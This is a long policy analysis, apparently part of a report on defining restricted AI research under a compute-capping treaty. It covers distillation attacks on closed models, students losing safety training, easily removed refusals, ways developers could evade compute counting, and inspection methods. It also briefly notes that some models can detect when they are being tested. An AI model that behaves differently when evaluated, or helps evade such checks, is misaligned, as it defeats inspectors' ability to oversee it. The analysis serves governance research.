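The open models were also cheaper. An attempt using the maximum number of tokens on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about skills other than hacking.

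Newer results suggest that the gap on hacking may be growing again. In October 2026, a study listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models. The two indices measure different things, so some of the apparent change may come from the choice of tests.

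Public tests could also overrate open models. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the private benchmarks are more accurate, the four-month gap could be closer to eight months. But the analysis also points out that testers often run open models through outside companies to keep their questions private, and these companies may run the models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

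A model with open weights may still need expensive hardware. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That lag is more relevant to a drafter worried about hobbyists than the four months it takes for the first comparable open model to appear.

### How much of the lag distillation explains

The main evidence that distillation plays a large role comes from the companies that own the teacher models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models and argued that distillation lets a competitor gain powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns the same month.

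In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert examines Anthropic's figures on distillation. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, which Lambert thinks is too few to have much effect on a major model. It attributed 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, mostly about programming and using software tools. Lambert estimates that these two companies' exchanges total 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. That is 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens of comparable data in Olmo 3, and he accepts that it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

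With exchanges of that length, the training would be more visible under MIRI's drafts than it would be with the thousand tokens guessed earlier. For a model with 100 billion weights, one pass would require between 9 × 10²² and 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take sixteen H100 chips between two and six months. The developer would have to report the run, and the run might break the cap on post-training. Using a smaller student or carefully selecting the best answers would bring the compute back down.

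Even so, Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to what the leading Chinese companies can do. Outputs from a given teacher sometimes make a student worse, and finding out which outputs help is a research problem. The best models also now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the compute for this goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. Chinese companies' published work shows that they are good at reinforcement learning.

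In his later post, Lambert gives distillation an even narrower role, saying it is most useful for the first round of fine-tuning when a model moves into a new area, such as difficult physics problems, where American labs are far ahead. Months of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning follow. As developers have scaled up reinforcement learning, the share of performance that comes from the first round has fallen. Developers also can't distil a model before they have access to it, and Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have been used in training either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

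Others agree with Lambert on the main point. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls the effect oversold and says Chinese progress would not slow much if access ended, though it grants that a frontier model's answers are a very efficient way to start a model off on reasoning. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She added that it can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model, and that public information does not show how large the boost is.

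The case for taking distillation more seriously rests on access to chips. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that API access partly circumvents American controls on selling advanced chips to China. The memo concedes that people disagree about how well distillation works, and that doing it at scale still takes substantial compute. Lambert accepts the argument about circumvention. He calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone, because a company that cannot buy chips can pay for answers computed on someone else's.

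Anthropic and Lambert both have a stake in this dispute, since Anthropic sells the models that it says others are copying, and Lambert's own open models rely on distillation. They also disagree less than it seems, because Anthropic has shown how much data the companies collected, while Lambert is estimating how much the data affected their models. A direct test would require one company to train the same model with and without the data, and nobody has published one.

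Late 2026 may offer an indirect test of how much distillation spreads capability. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that DeepSeek is struggling with tighter restrictions. The article says that the lag of Chinese models, which Mozilla put at three to six months in September, could grow to nine. But the United States also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies over the same period, so it would be unclear which change caused a wider gap.

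Most of this argument concerns a few Chinese companies with thousands of chips and strong research teams. N(L) includes every actor, and distillation probably matters more to those with fewer resources. Lambert himself says that it can produce massive gains for a developer without a full training pipeline. A university group that cannot afford large-scale reinforcement learning can still train an open model on a few billion tokens of reasoning from another developer's model, as the student models distilled from R1 show. If the leading labs stopped distilling, N(L) might change little for levels near the frontier but a good deal for levels a year or two behind it.

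Cutting off American APIs would not stop these smaller actors, because they can use open models as teachers. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open models, according to Lambert. Once a developer publishes a strong model, anyone can distil it into smaller ones without asking, and the developer can't stop them by closing their accounts.

### Capabilities without safeguards

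The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents the large AI developers, warns in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distilling a model's core capabilities does not necessarily copy its safety measures. It gives the example of a distilled model that keeps strong coding skills but has learned little, if any, of the original model's safety training.

Some protections cannot transfer to a student at all. The developer of a closed model can monitor conversations, run separate filters on the answers and ban users, but it does all of this on its own servers. Other protections, such as a trained habit of refusing to help with a weapon, are in the weights. A student can learn this habit only if refusals appear in the collected answers, and someone who asks a teacher for mathematics and code will collect very few. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits its teacher's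 biases even when the text it trains on is unbiased.

Recent open models have weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but this hardly hindered the tests, and Kimi K3 helped the British and American testers with exploits without objecting. These results don't show that distillation weakened the safeguards, because the companies may have put less effort into refusals. Releasing the weights would have undermined the refusals anyway, since AISI notes that anyone with a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily.

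The loss of safeguards therefore matters most when distillation produces a capable model that nobody would otherwise have had in that form. Suppose a closed model can help with a pathogen but refuses to. Thousands of customers use it, and the developer can watch for the few who try to misuse it. A customer who distils its knowledge of biology then has a somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors. A drafter worried about misuse could consider this second model more dangerous, although it scores lower on every test.

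## When distillation raises the best achievable capability

Distillation can raise the best achievable capability when developers combine it with search, so a drafter who only wants to stop new records has a reason to restrict that use. The drafter has no such reason when a company shrinks its own model into a cheaper version, since a student that only imitates its teacher ends up slightly less capable. That argument is weaker under a compute cap. Distilled models might also speed up AI research by doing some of it cheaply, though there is little evidence for this yet.

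### Learning from a model that predates the treaty

Suppose a treaty caps new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the most capable model is an older one trained with 5 × 10²⁶. A developer who trains on ordinary text within the cap will get a much weaker model. Using the same compute to train a student on the old model's answers as well will probably produce a better model than text alone would. F does not change, because the student is still worse than the old model, but the capped frontier rises without any new invention.

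The size of the rise depends on how much compute distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. This saving is equivalent to giving the student 2.5 times as much compute, which would add about 0.15 points on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, roughly a quarter of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

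Pistillo and Villalobos assume a saving of up to tenfold, which would add 0.39 points. That seems generous, because much of their evidence concerns the size of the student, such as Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A student a tenth the size of its teacher gives a tenfold saving only if it can do everything the teacher can, and the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could not.

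Distillation uses up some of the treaty's safety margin, which is the gap between the capped frontier and F. While the best permitted model is far below the record, a surprising new method is unlikely to push it past the record at once, so the treaty body has time to respond. A drafter might not mind distillation if F were the only concern, because the old model exists anyway and, under the MIRI drafts, people could go on using it in monitored data centres, so a weaker copy adds nothing to F.

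A new student also has more room to improve than its teacher, because the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit on further training of older models that is ten times lower than the limit on training new ones.

### What counts towards the cap

Whether such a student is legal depends on which operations the treaty counts. Suppose the student has 10 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including 100 billion that the old model wrote. At six operations per weight per token, training the student takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The old model uses a trillion weights for each token, so it takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP to write one token and 2 × 10²³ to write all 100 billion.

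| What the treaty counts | Total FLOP | Compared with a cap of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9 × 10²³ | 10% under |
| That, plus generating the teacher's answers | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10% over |
| Both, plus training the teacher | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 500 times over |

Counting the teacher's answers makes little practical difference here, because the developer could make the student legal again by asking for 50 billion tokens instead of 100 billion or by using a smaller teacher.

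If the teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total, no student of a model trained above the cap could be legal, not even a weak one meant for a phone. A treaty could divide the teacher's compute among all its students, but when the first one is trained, nobody knows how many will follow. A developer could also train thousands of tiny students to reduce each one's share.

The November draft does not address the problem directly. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. A teacher that writes answers isn't optimising parameters, so on a plain reading only the student's own training counts, and the student in the example is legal. Inspectors would still see the answers in the training data.

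### How the European Union counts

The European Union has had to settle a similar question under its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have extra safety duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what developers should include in that total. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

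Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (text that a model wrote) if the data isn't public, and compute used to generate samples that the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

The guidelines do not count the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, and they give no reason for this exception. The reason may be that a parent model sold in the EU would have duties of its own if it was large enough. That would make sense for a law that assigns duties to developers, but it is less relevant to a treaty that tries to limit what anyone can build.

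By the EU's method, the student in the example used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would be over a cap of 10²⁴. But the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a developer who honestly estimated 9 × 10²³ would be within that margin and under the cap. Thirty percent is reasonable for a threshold that triggers paperwork and safety tests, but a treaty that bans everything above a limit would need a tighter margin, or a lower limit that allows for the error.

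The EU also excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This is practical, but it creates a loophole. If the developer in the example posted the teacher's 100 billion tokens online, they would no longer count toward the cap, and the student would drop back under it. Everyone else could then train on them too. A treaty that aimed to hold down the capped frontier but copied this exemption would therefore encourage developers to raise N(L).

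The EU also treats building on a model's weights differently from training on its answers. A developer who starts from an existing model's weights, or merges several models, has to count the compute that went into those weights, but one who transfers much of the same ability by training on the model's answers does not. For the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the compute total would include Alibaba's original training of Qwen and, if the training examples were private, the compute used to generate them with R1, but not the compute used to train R1.

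Five months before the guidelines came out, Pistillo and Villalobos recommended nearly the opposite. One of their proposals is to regulate any student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. Under a treaty, that would have the same effect as counting the teacher's training compute. Their other proposal is a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. With a treaty cap of 10²⁴, the limit for a student would be 10²³, and the student in the example would have used nine times that much.

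The lower threshold is more flexible because it would allow small models distilled from powerful ones. But inspectors would need to decide which models count as distilled. The web now contains so much AI-written text that almost any new language model has learned something from an older one. A treaty would probably need a minimum, such as a share of the training data that the developer knows came from another model.

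Pistillo and Villalobos also warn of "incognito" teachers. A developer could train a model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below it. Under a treaty, the equivalent would be a strong internal model that a company had never announced. Inspectors could not count the compute used to train a teacher they didn't know about.

Even with a known teacher, it would be hard to detect someone generating the 100 billion tokens. One exempt 16-chip cluster could do it in just under five months, and ten could do it in about two weeks. The clusters would not need fast connections between them, since each answer is independent of the others. The November draft limits an exempt cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory. A teacher with a trillion weights would just about fit, because it takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each weight is stored as one byte. To an inspector,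 the work would look like ordinary use of an old model, which is allowed.

### Search followed by distillation

A student that only imitates stops improving once it matches its teacher, but it can keep improving if the teacher does. One way to get a better teacher is to let a model search, trying many possibilities before it commits to an answer, and then train the model to produce the result of the search directly. The improved model can search more effectively, which gives it better results to learn from. Anthony, Tian and Barber described this method in 2017 and called it expert iteration.

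The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built the same year to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It began by playing at random, knowing only the rules. A neural network looked at the board and produced two things: a probability p for each possible move, and an estimate v of who would win. A search procedure then used the network to explore about 800 continuations and produced a better set of probabilities, π, based on which moves it had explored most. AlphaZero chose its move from π, played the game to the end against itself, and recorded the result z as a win, a draw or a loss. Leaving out a minor term, the network then trained on this loss:

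loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) × ln p(a)

The first part trains the network to predict the winner. The second is the distillation loss, with the search as the teacher. But here the teacher is the student's own network with extra computation, so the teacher improves whenever the student does. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

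Much of the strength of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, came from search. DeepMind rated it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. It reached 5,185 with search, but the trained network alone reached only 3,055, slightly below the first version of AlphaGo to beat a professional. The distilled network was therefore far weaker than its teacher, the network combined with search. The gain came from repeating the cycle, because each better network made the next search stronger.

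Language models can do something similar when a computer can check the answers. In January 2025, researchers at Microsoft described rStar-Math, in which a small language model solves mathematics problems step by step while a tree search tries alternative steps and a second model scores them. The successful solutions then train the next version of both models. After four rounds on about 747,000 problems, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on the MATH benchmark, 4.5 points above OpenAI's o1-preview, a much larger model.

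The 90% figure includes search while answering, so part of the gain came from running the model for longer. It also comes from a single test in a subject where answers are easy to check. The small model was not better than o1-preview in general, so the result did not raise F. But it shows that a student can greatly outperform the model it started from, and that a small model can outperform a much larger one in a narrow field.

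DeepSeek used the same pattern on a much larger model. It first trained its base model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which raised the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of many answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. Further training can try to capture this kind of gain. To make the final R1, DeepSeek had an intermediate model write several answers to each question, kept the correct ones, trained a fresh copy of the base model on them, and then did more trial and error. It is hard to say how much of R1's performance came from each step.

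### Why the loop is hard to cap

Search uses far more compute than the training that follows it. AlphaZero used about 5,000 chips to play the games it learned from and fewer than a hundred to train the network.

Suppose a language model with 100 billion weights makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems, using 5,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts takes about 10²³ FLOP. If the developer keeps one good answer per problem, training on those answers takes only 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a treaty counted only the training, a round would be well below the 10²² FLOP at which the MIRI drafts require a report. Under the EU's method, all 100 attempts per problem would count, and ten rounds would reach the proposed cap.

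The November draft might cover this better than it covers ordinary distillation, because its definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play", which describes AlphaZero's games well. A language model attempting mathematics problems may not count as self-play, though, and if it doesn't, the search might pass as ordinary use of the model.

Such a loop could raise F as well as the capped frontier. The owner of the record model could run the loop on that model, and the treaty would limit only the further training, which takes relatively little compute. A developer within the cap could first distil a student from an old model, which could bring the student close to the old record, and then improve it by search, possibly past that record.

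The loop would probably not work equally well everywhere, because it needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. A computer can check who won a chess game or test a piece of code, but nobody has an equally easy test of whether a research plan is sensible or a diplomatic strategy will work. A model trained this way may become excellent at mathematics and programming while improving much less at other things. That might still worry a drafter, because programming is useful for building better AI.

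If F includes the best system anyone can run, however slowly, then the first search raises F before any distillation happens, so one could argue that the gain comes from search rather than distillation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can match a model trained with about 100 times as much compute. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding. Distillation trains the gain into the model, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the search every time and can seek further gains by starting the next round from the improved model.

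A definition of distillation that requires the student to be smaller than its teacher, like the one in New York's original RAISE bill, would exclude AlphaZero and R1, where the student was the same size as the teacher.

### Cheaper models as research labour

Distilled models need less compute to run, so the same chips can do more work. If that work includes AI research, distillation could raise F indirectly, even when every student is weaker than its teacher. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective. Interviews and employment records can reveal what a few thousand people are working on, but not what a model is doing on a server.

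A halt on large training runs might make this more likely, because it would free many chips to run existing models. Distillation would also make the work harder to monitor, because the exempt 16-chip cluster can hold only one copy of a model with a trillion weights but could hold a few dozen copies of a student with 30 billion. Barnett suggests that if dangerous models already existed, inspectors could look for forbidden work, including AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Either approach would require monitoring even small clusters.

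The weak point of the argument is that cheap labour is useful only if it is good enough. Suppose a research task has ten steps, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A teacher that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60% of its attempts, and a student that is right 85% of the time will succeed in about 20%. If the student costs a fifth as much to run, it still completes more tasks for the same money, provided that it is cheap to check which attempts succeeded. With thirty steps, the teacher succeeds about 21% of the time and the student less than 1%, so the student's lower price no longer makes up for its errors. Distilled models would therefore help most with short tasks that are easy to check, such as writing and testing code.

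Research also involves waiting for experiments. If s is the share of a project's time that AI can take over, and AI does that part k times faster, then the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If AI does half of the work ten times faster, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed, because the other half would take as long as before. Under a treaty, the cap would also limit the size of experiments, which would probably slow big discoveries more than small improvements.

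Evidence on whether AI labour speeds up AI research is limited, and very little of it concerns distilled models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models of the time did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer, though models have improved a great deal since. They cite independent forecasts that AI research will be automated between 2028 and 2033, and note that some large technology companies say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. But a company can write much more code without making discoveries much faster, and Anthropic is reporting on its own product.

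People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well. They thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without them. The tools were from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do, but it is a good reason to be careful with claims that rest on researchers' own impressions.

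Even if cheap AI labour speeds up research, that is a weak reason to restrict distillation in particular. Cheaper chips and better programming software would also speed up research, and a drafter who banned distillation on those grounds would have no obvious reason to allow them.

### Which meaning of "frontier" matters

A student that only imitates its teacher is harmless if "frontier" means F, whatever the treaty counts towards its cap. If "frontier" means the capped frontier, the student can be a problem whenever its teacher was trained with more compute than the treaty now allows. The drafter then has to choose between counting the teacher's training towards the cap, which would forbid many harmless small models, and counting only the teacher's answers, which a developer can often get around by using fewer of them.

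Search followed by distillation can raise the capped frontier when developers use it within the cap, and it can raise F when they use it on the record model or when a permitted model overtakes the old record. So far the gains are clearest in subjects where a computer can check the answer. The argument from cheap research labour also applies to both meanings, but nobody has shown that distilled models have sped up progress at the frontier.

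A definition aimed at limiting the best achievable capability could therefore allow most distillation, including a company making a smaller copy of a model it already has. It would have to cover research on transferring more capability from a teacher above the cap to a permitted model, and research on loops in which a model learns from its own search.

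## Applying each definition to real projects

A treaty's regulators would have to rule on particular projects, often before anyone knows how they will turn out. Suppose a treaty has capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP for some years. The drafters think a model becomes dangerous in a criminal's hands at capability level L, which takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP to reach with current methods. Twenty actors hold a model at L or could train one, and nobody has published the weights of such a model.

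The table applies a rule of each kind to eight projects. Since the cap is in force, the frontier-raising rule protects the capped frontier.

| Project | Frontier-raising rule | Diffusion-focused rule |
|---|---|---|
| An optimiser that halves training compute | Restricted | Restricted |
| A small model distilled to match a large one | Allowed, unless the large model used more compute than the cap | Restricted if a new actor ends up with a model at L |
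| Compression that fits a model onto a phone | Allowed | Restricted if the method also works on models at L |
| A new training dataset for the strongest permitted models | Restricted | Restricted if others are likely to get it |
| A training method that works only at very large scale | Restricted if it helps within the cap | Allowed |
| A narrow medical model | Allowed | Allowed |
| An interpretability study | Allowed | Allowed |
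| A more efficient chip | Allowed | Restricted |

The optimiser is the easiest case. It gives every permitted run the equivalent of twice the compute, which adds about 0.12 points on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, or a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It also halves the compute needed to reach L, so someone training in secret on an exempt 16-chip cluster would get there in 11 months instead of nearly two years.

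### Where the rules disagree

Distilling a permitted model into a smaller one doesn't raise the capped frontier, and it increases N(L), the number of actors who can reach level L, only if someone new gets access to the smaller model. But distillation is part of why AI gets cheaper to use so quickly, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, so a strict diffusion-focused rule would restrict much of what makes AI affordable for ordinary users.

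Compression usually means storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte, which fits on a phone. The compressed model is no better than the original, so a frontier-raising rule gives no reason to restrict the work. If the model is also well below L, neither rule gives a reason to restrict the phone version. But going from one byte to half a byte would let a model with a trillion weights run on seven H100 chips instead of thirteen. Regulators therefore can't judge a compression method by the model its inventors tested it on.

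A better dataset immediately raises the capped frontier, and it also raises N(L) if it leaks. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that hackers had recently taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies, and that much of it could probably help train advanced models. Regulators applying a diffusion-focused rule would be wise to assume that a valuable dataset will leak.

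The method that works only at very large scale adds nobody to N(L), since anyone who can train at that scale can already reach L. If it helps only above the cap, it doesn't raise the capped frontier either. A cautious drafter might still restrict the method, because a state that abandoned the treaty could use it at once. Scher and colleagues worry about "breakout time", the time a state would need to build a superintelligence after deciding to ignore the agreement.

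A more efficient chip, like a cheaper one, lets more actors reach L without raising the capped frontier.

### Projects that neither rule should catch

A model that looks for tumours in X-rays has almost no general ability, so it falls under neither rule. The project becomes a hard case only if its makers invent a training method that also works outside medicine, because the method could then fall under both rules. Regulators could test this by checking whether the method still works on an unrelated subject. A single scale of general capability can also miss a dangerous narrow model. For instance, a model that predicts how toxic a drug will be could help someone search for poisons. A treaty meant to cover such models would need a separate rule for them.

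Interpretability research studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Researchers would need to do more of it during a halt, because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years. But they could do restricted work by accident, for example by finding that a third of a model's weights do almost nothing, which would show how to make the model smaller. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain such discoveries. This helps only if the researchers recognise what they have found and do not expect to be punished for reporting it.

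### What regulators would have to prove

Under a frontier-raising rule, regulators have to predict what a method will do in a large run when they usually have results only from small ones. Suppose the optimiser's inventors test it on runs of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, and find that it halves the compute needed at the larger size. The regulators want to know what it does at 10²⁴, ten thousand times more compute. Suppose that the saving changes with the size of the run, C, like this:

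saving at C = 2 × (C / 10²⁰)^a

If a is 0.05, the method helps more as runs get bigger, and at 10²⁴ FLOP it cuts the compute needed 3.2-fold. If a is −0.05, it cuts the compute only 1.3-fold at that scale. In the smaller of the two tests, the savings would be 1.8-fold and 2.2-fold respectively, and random variation between small training runs could easily hide that difference.

Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. The transformer's advantage over older designs, by contrast, grew with scale. Regulators who rely on small experiments could therefore restrict ideas that would not scale and allow ones that would. A large run could settle the question, but regulators would have to allow the research before they could decide whether to forbid it.

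So the outcome would often depend on who has the burden of proof. Most methods would pass if regulators had to show that a method will help at scale, but few would if researchers had to show that it won't. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials, and thinks automated screening could make this much faster than medical review. He accepts that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses.

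Under a diffusion-focused rule, regulators first have to choose the level L. One candidate is Barnett's category of catastrophically dangerous models, which also includes any model that someone could modify to become dangerous. Including those modifiable models lowers L a great deal, because a developer can teach a fairly weak model new skills. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests a narrower target. It treats the ability to do AI research as the most worrying capability, and proposes limiting the most dangerous capabilities while encouraging the most helpful ones.

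Scher gives an example of a rule that is easier to turn into a test. Code could make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The first condition is easy to state, but it would make the model worse at ordinary programming. The second depends on tests that can show what a model can do but can't rule out that it could do more.

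The regulators then have to find out who is just below L. If 30 actors could manage between half and all of the 9 × 10²³ FLOP needed, publishing the optimiser would raise N(L) from 20 to 50. If nobody were in that range, publishing it would not change N(L) for now. Regulators can probably make this count for large companies. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Counting universities, start-ups and criminals is much harder.

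The range just below L is probably crowded in any case. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $630,000, and the optimiser cuts this to about $315,000. Thousands of organisations could pay either amount. The treaty's approval system and a lack of skilled staff keep most of them below L, and regulators can't infer either from a company's budget.

### How much compute the research needs

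A rule that nobody can check is of little use in a treaty between rivals. The main physical evidence of AI research is the compute it uses, and much research uses very little. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each, he estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and the power of the hardware its inventors used.

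Eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the methods. About half also needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Someone with one H100 could repeat all of its experiments in about a day.

A quarter of the methods needed almost no operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could know the result would be the same without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which splits a model's memory use across chips, required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so a limit on chips would have stopped it even though a limit on operations would not have.

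The true amounts were higher, because these figures leave out failed experiments, later tests of whether a method held up at scale, unpublished work at closed labs, and post-training, where much of the recent progress has come from. But researchers under a treaty would be more careful with their compute, and Barnett thinks that strict limits could steer them towards methods that suit small runs. In that case, a treaty might unintentionally encourage the research that a diffusion-focused rule is supposed to prevent.

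The compute used to develop new methods is also growing, by about 2.5 times a year among methods that used a significant amount. If the trend continued to 2028, a typical method would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop, which would be hard to do outside a monitored data centre. This would help inspectors with frontier research, but less with research on compression or on training with gaming computers, because people can do that research on the small machines it is meant for.

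### Checking code, data and results

The largest monitored data centres are a good place to look for cheating because they are useful to cheats. Scher proposes that anyone training a model on monitored chips should submit the code, and that inspectors should check it for methods not known before the treaty. A secret project could develop a better optimiser on a few hidden chips, but its inventors would have to reveal it to use it in a large run on monitored chips. An automated reviewer could examine the code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets.

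This kind of review suits a rule against raising the frontier, because developers are likely to need large runs to raise the capped frontier. It is less effective for a rule focused on diffusion, because someone who distils a strong model into a small one may never need a monitored chip, and the people who use the small model may not need one either.

Inspectors could also examine training data and limit how much of it is AI-generated, which subjects it covers, or which models may generate it. The last limit is the most useful for controlling distillation. For example, a treaty could allow permitted models to learn only from teachers below L, which would avoid arguments over how to count the teacher's compute. Scher suggests using software that detects AI-written text, but the methods for proving that a developer trained a model on the data it declared are not ready yet.

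A limit on teachers would also require inspectors to trace where data came from, sometimes through several models. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert describes developers who use a GPT model to make a small set of examples, then use those examples to train a specialised model that turns PDF files into clean text. They run a huge number of documents through the specialised model and train a new general model on the result. Lambert asks whether that last model counts as distilled from GPT. Under a rule about which models may generate data, whether the developers broke the law would depend on the answer, though GPT contributed very little to the final model's knowledge.

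Inspectors could also test the models themselves. If a treaty holds compute steady and stops research, new models should not get much better, so an unexplained improvement is a reason to investigate. On Ho and colleagues' scale, if a permitted model scored 0.2 points more than known methods could explain, the gap would correspond to about three times as much effective compute. Its developer might have found a better method, broken the cap, trained the model with a forbidden teacher model, or tuned it to the test. Scher accepts that test results cannot prove a violation, partly because some models can now detect when they are being tested. Inspectors also cannot test a model they never get to see.

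The chip project is probably the easiest on the list to check, although only the diffusion-focused rule restricts it. Chip designers rely on software from a few companies, including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and only a handful of manufacturers can make the most advanced chips. Scher suggests that inspectors work with both groups. Compression is probably the hardest to check, since a programmer can do it at home with a published model.

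For hidden projects, Scher expects the best tools to be whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. He cites an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money the government recovers, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An informant's report that a project exists may be enough to enforce a rule against new capability records. But under a rule limiting how many people can reach a given level, the offender could be one person with a gaming computer and no colleagues to report them.

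### Objections to broad rules on distillation

The most direct arguments against broad rules on distillation concern American policy towards China, but many of them also apply to a global halt.

One objection is that distillation is an ordinary part of making AI. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and Toner notes that academics commonly distil commercial models in their research. Elon Musk, asked in court this year whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered "Partly." A rule against all distillation would therefore affect nearly every AI company and many people who pose no danger.

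Lambert thinks that American academics and small companies would lose the most from broad rules, because they depend on open models, many of them Chinese. Replacing those models would take more than six months, and in the meantime researchers would move to closed systems or leave the field. Chinese companies would probably continue anyway. He would prefer the government to target the behaviour that worries it, such as tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning, and to call it jailbreaking or abuse.

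Sokhansanj (2026) makes a legal argument for the same policy in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI. He does not think distillation is theft under current American law. Copyright does not protect text that a machine wrote by itself, distillation does not copy a patented invention, and it is hard to call an answer a trade secret when any customer can get it. Breaking a company's terms of service is not usually a crime either. But a customer who uses false accounts to regain access after a company cuts them off may be breaking the main American law against computer hacking. He wants the government to help companies detect this and share what they learn, and he warns that new property rights in model outputs would protect the large labs from competition.

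Policing access would be much cheaper than policing research, and it would leave universities alone. But it would leave large gaps in limiting N(L), because it does nothing to stop people from distilling open models, or a company from distilling its own model and publishing the result. Toner also warns that companies trying to block distillation would probably block some legitimate customers by mistake, and that the effort could divert resources from other threats, such as Chinese use of American models in cyberattacks.

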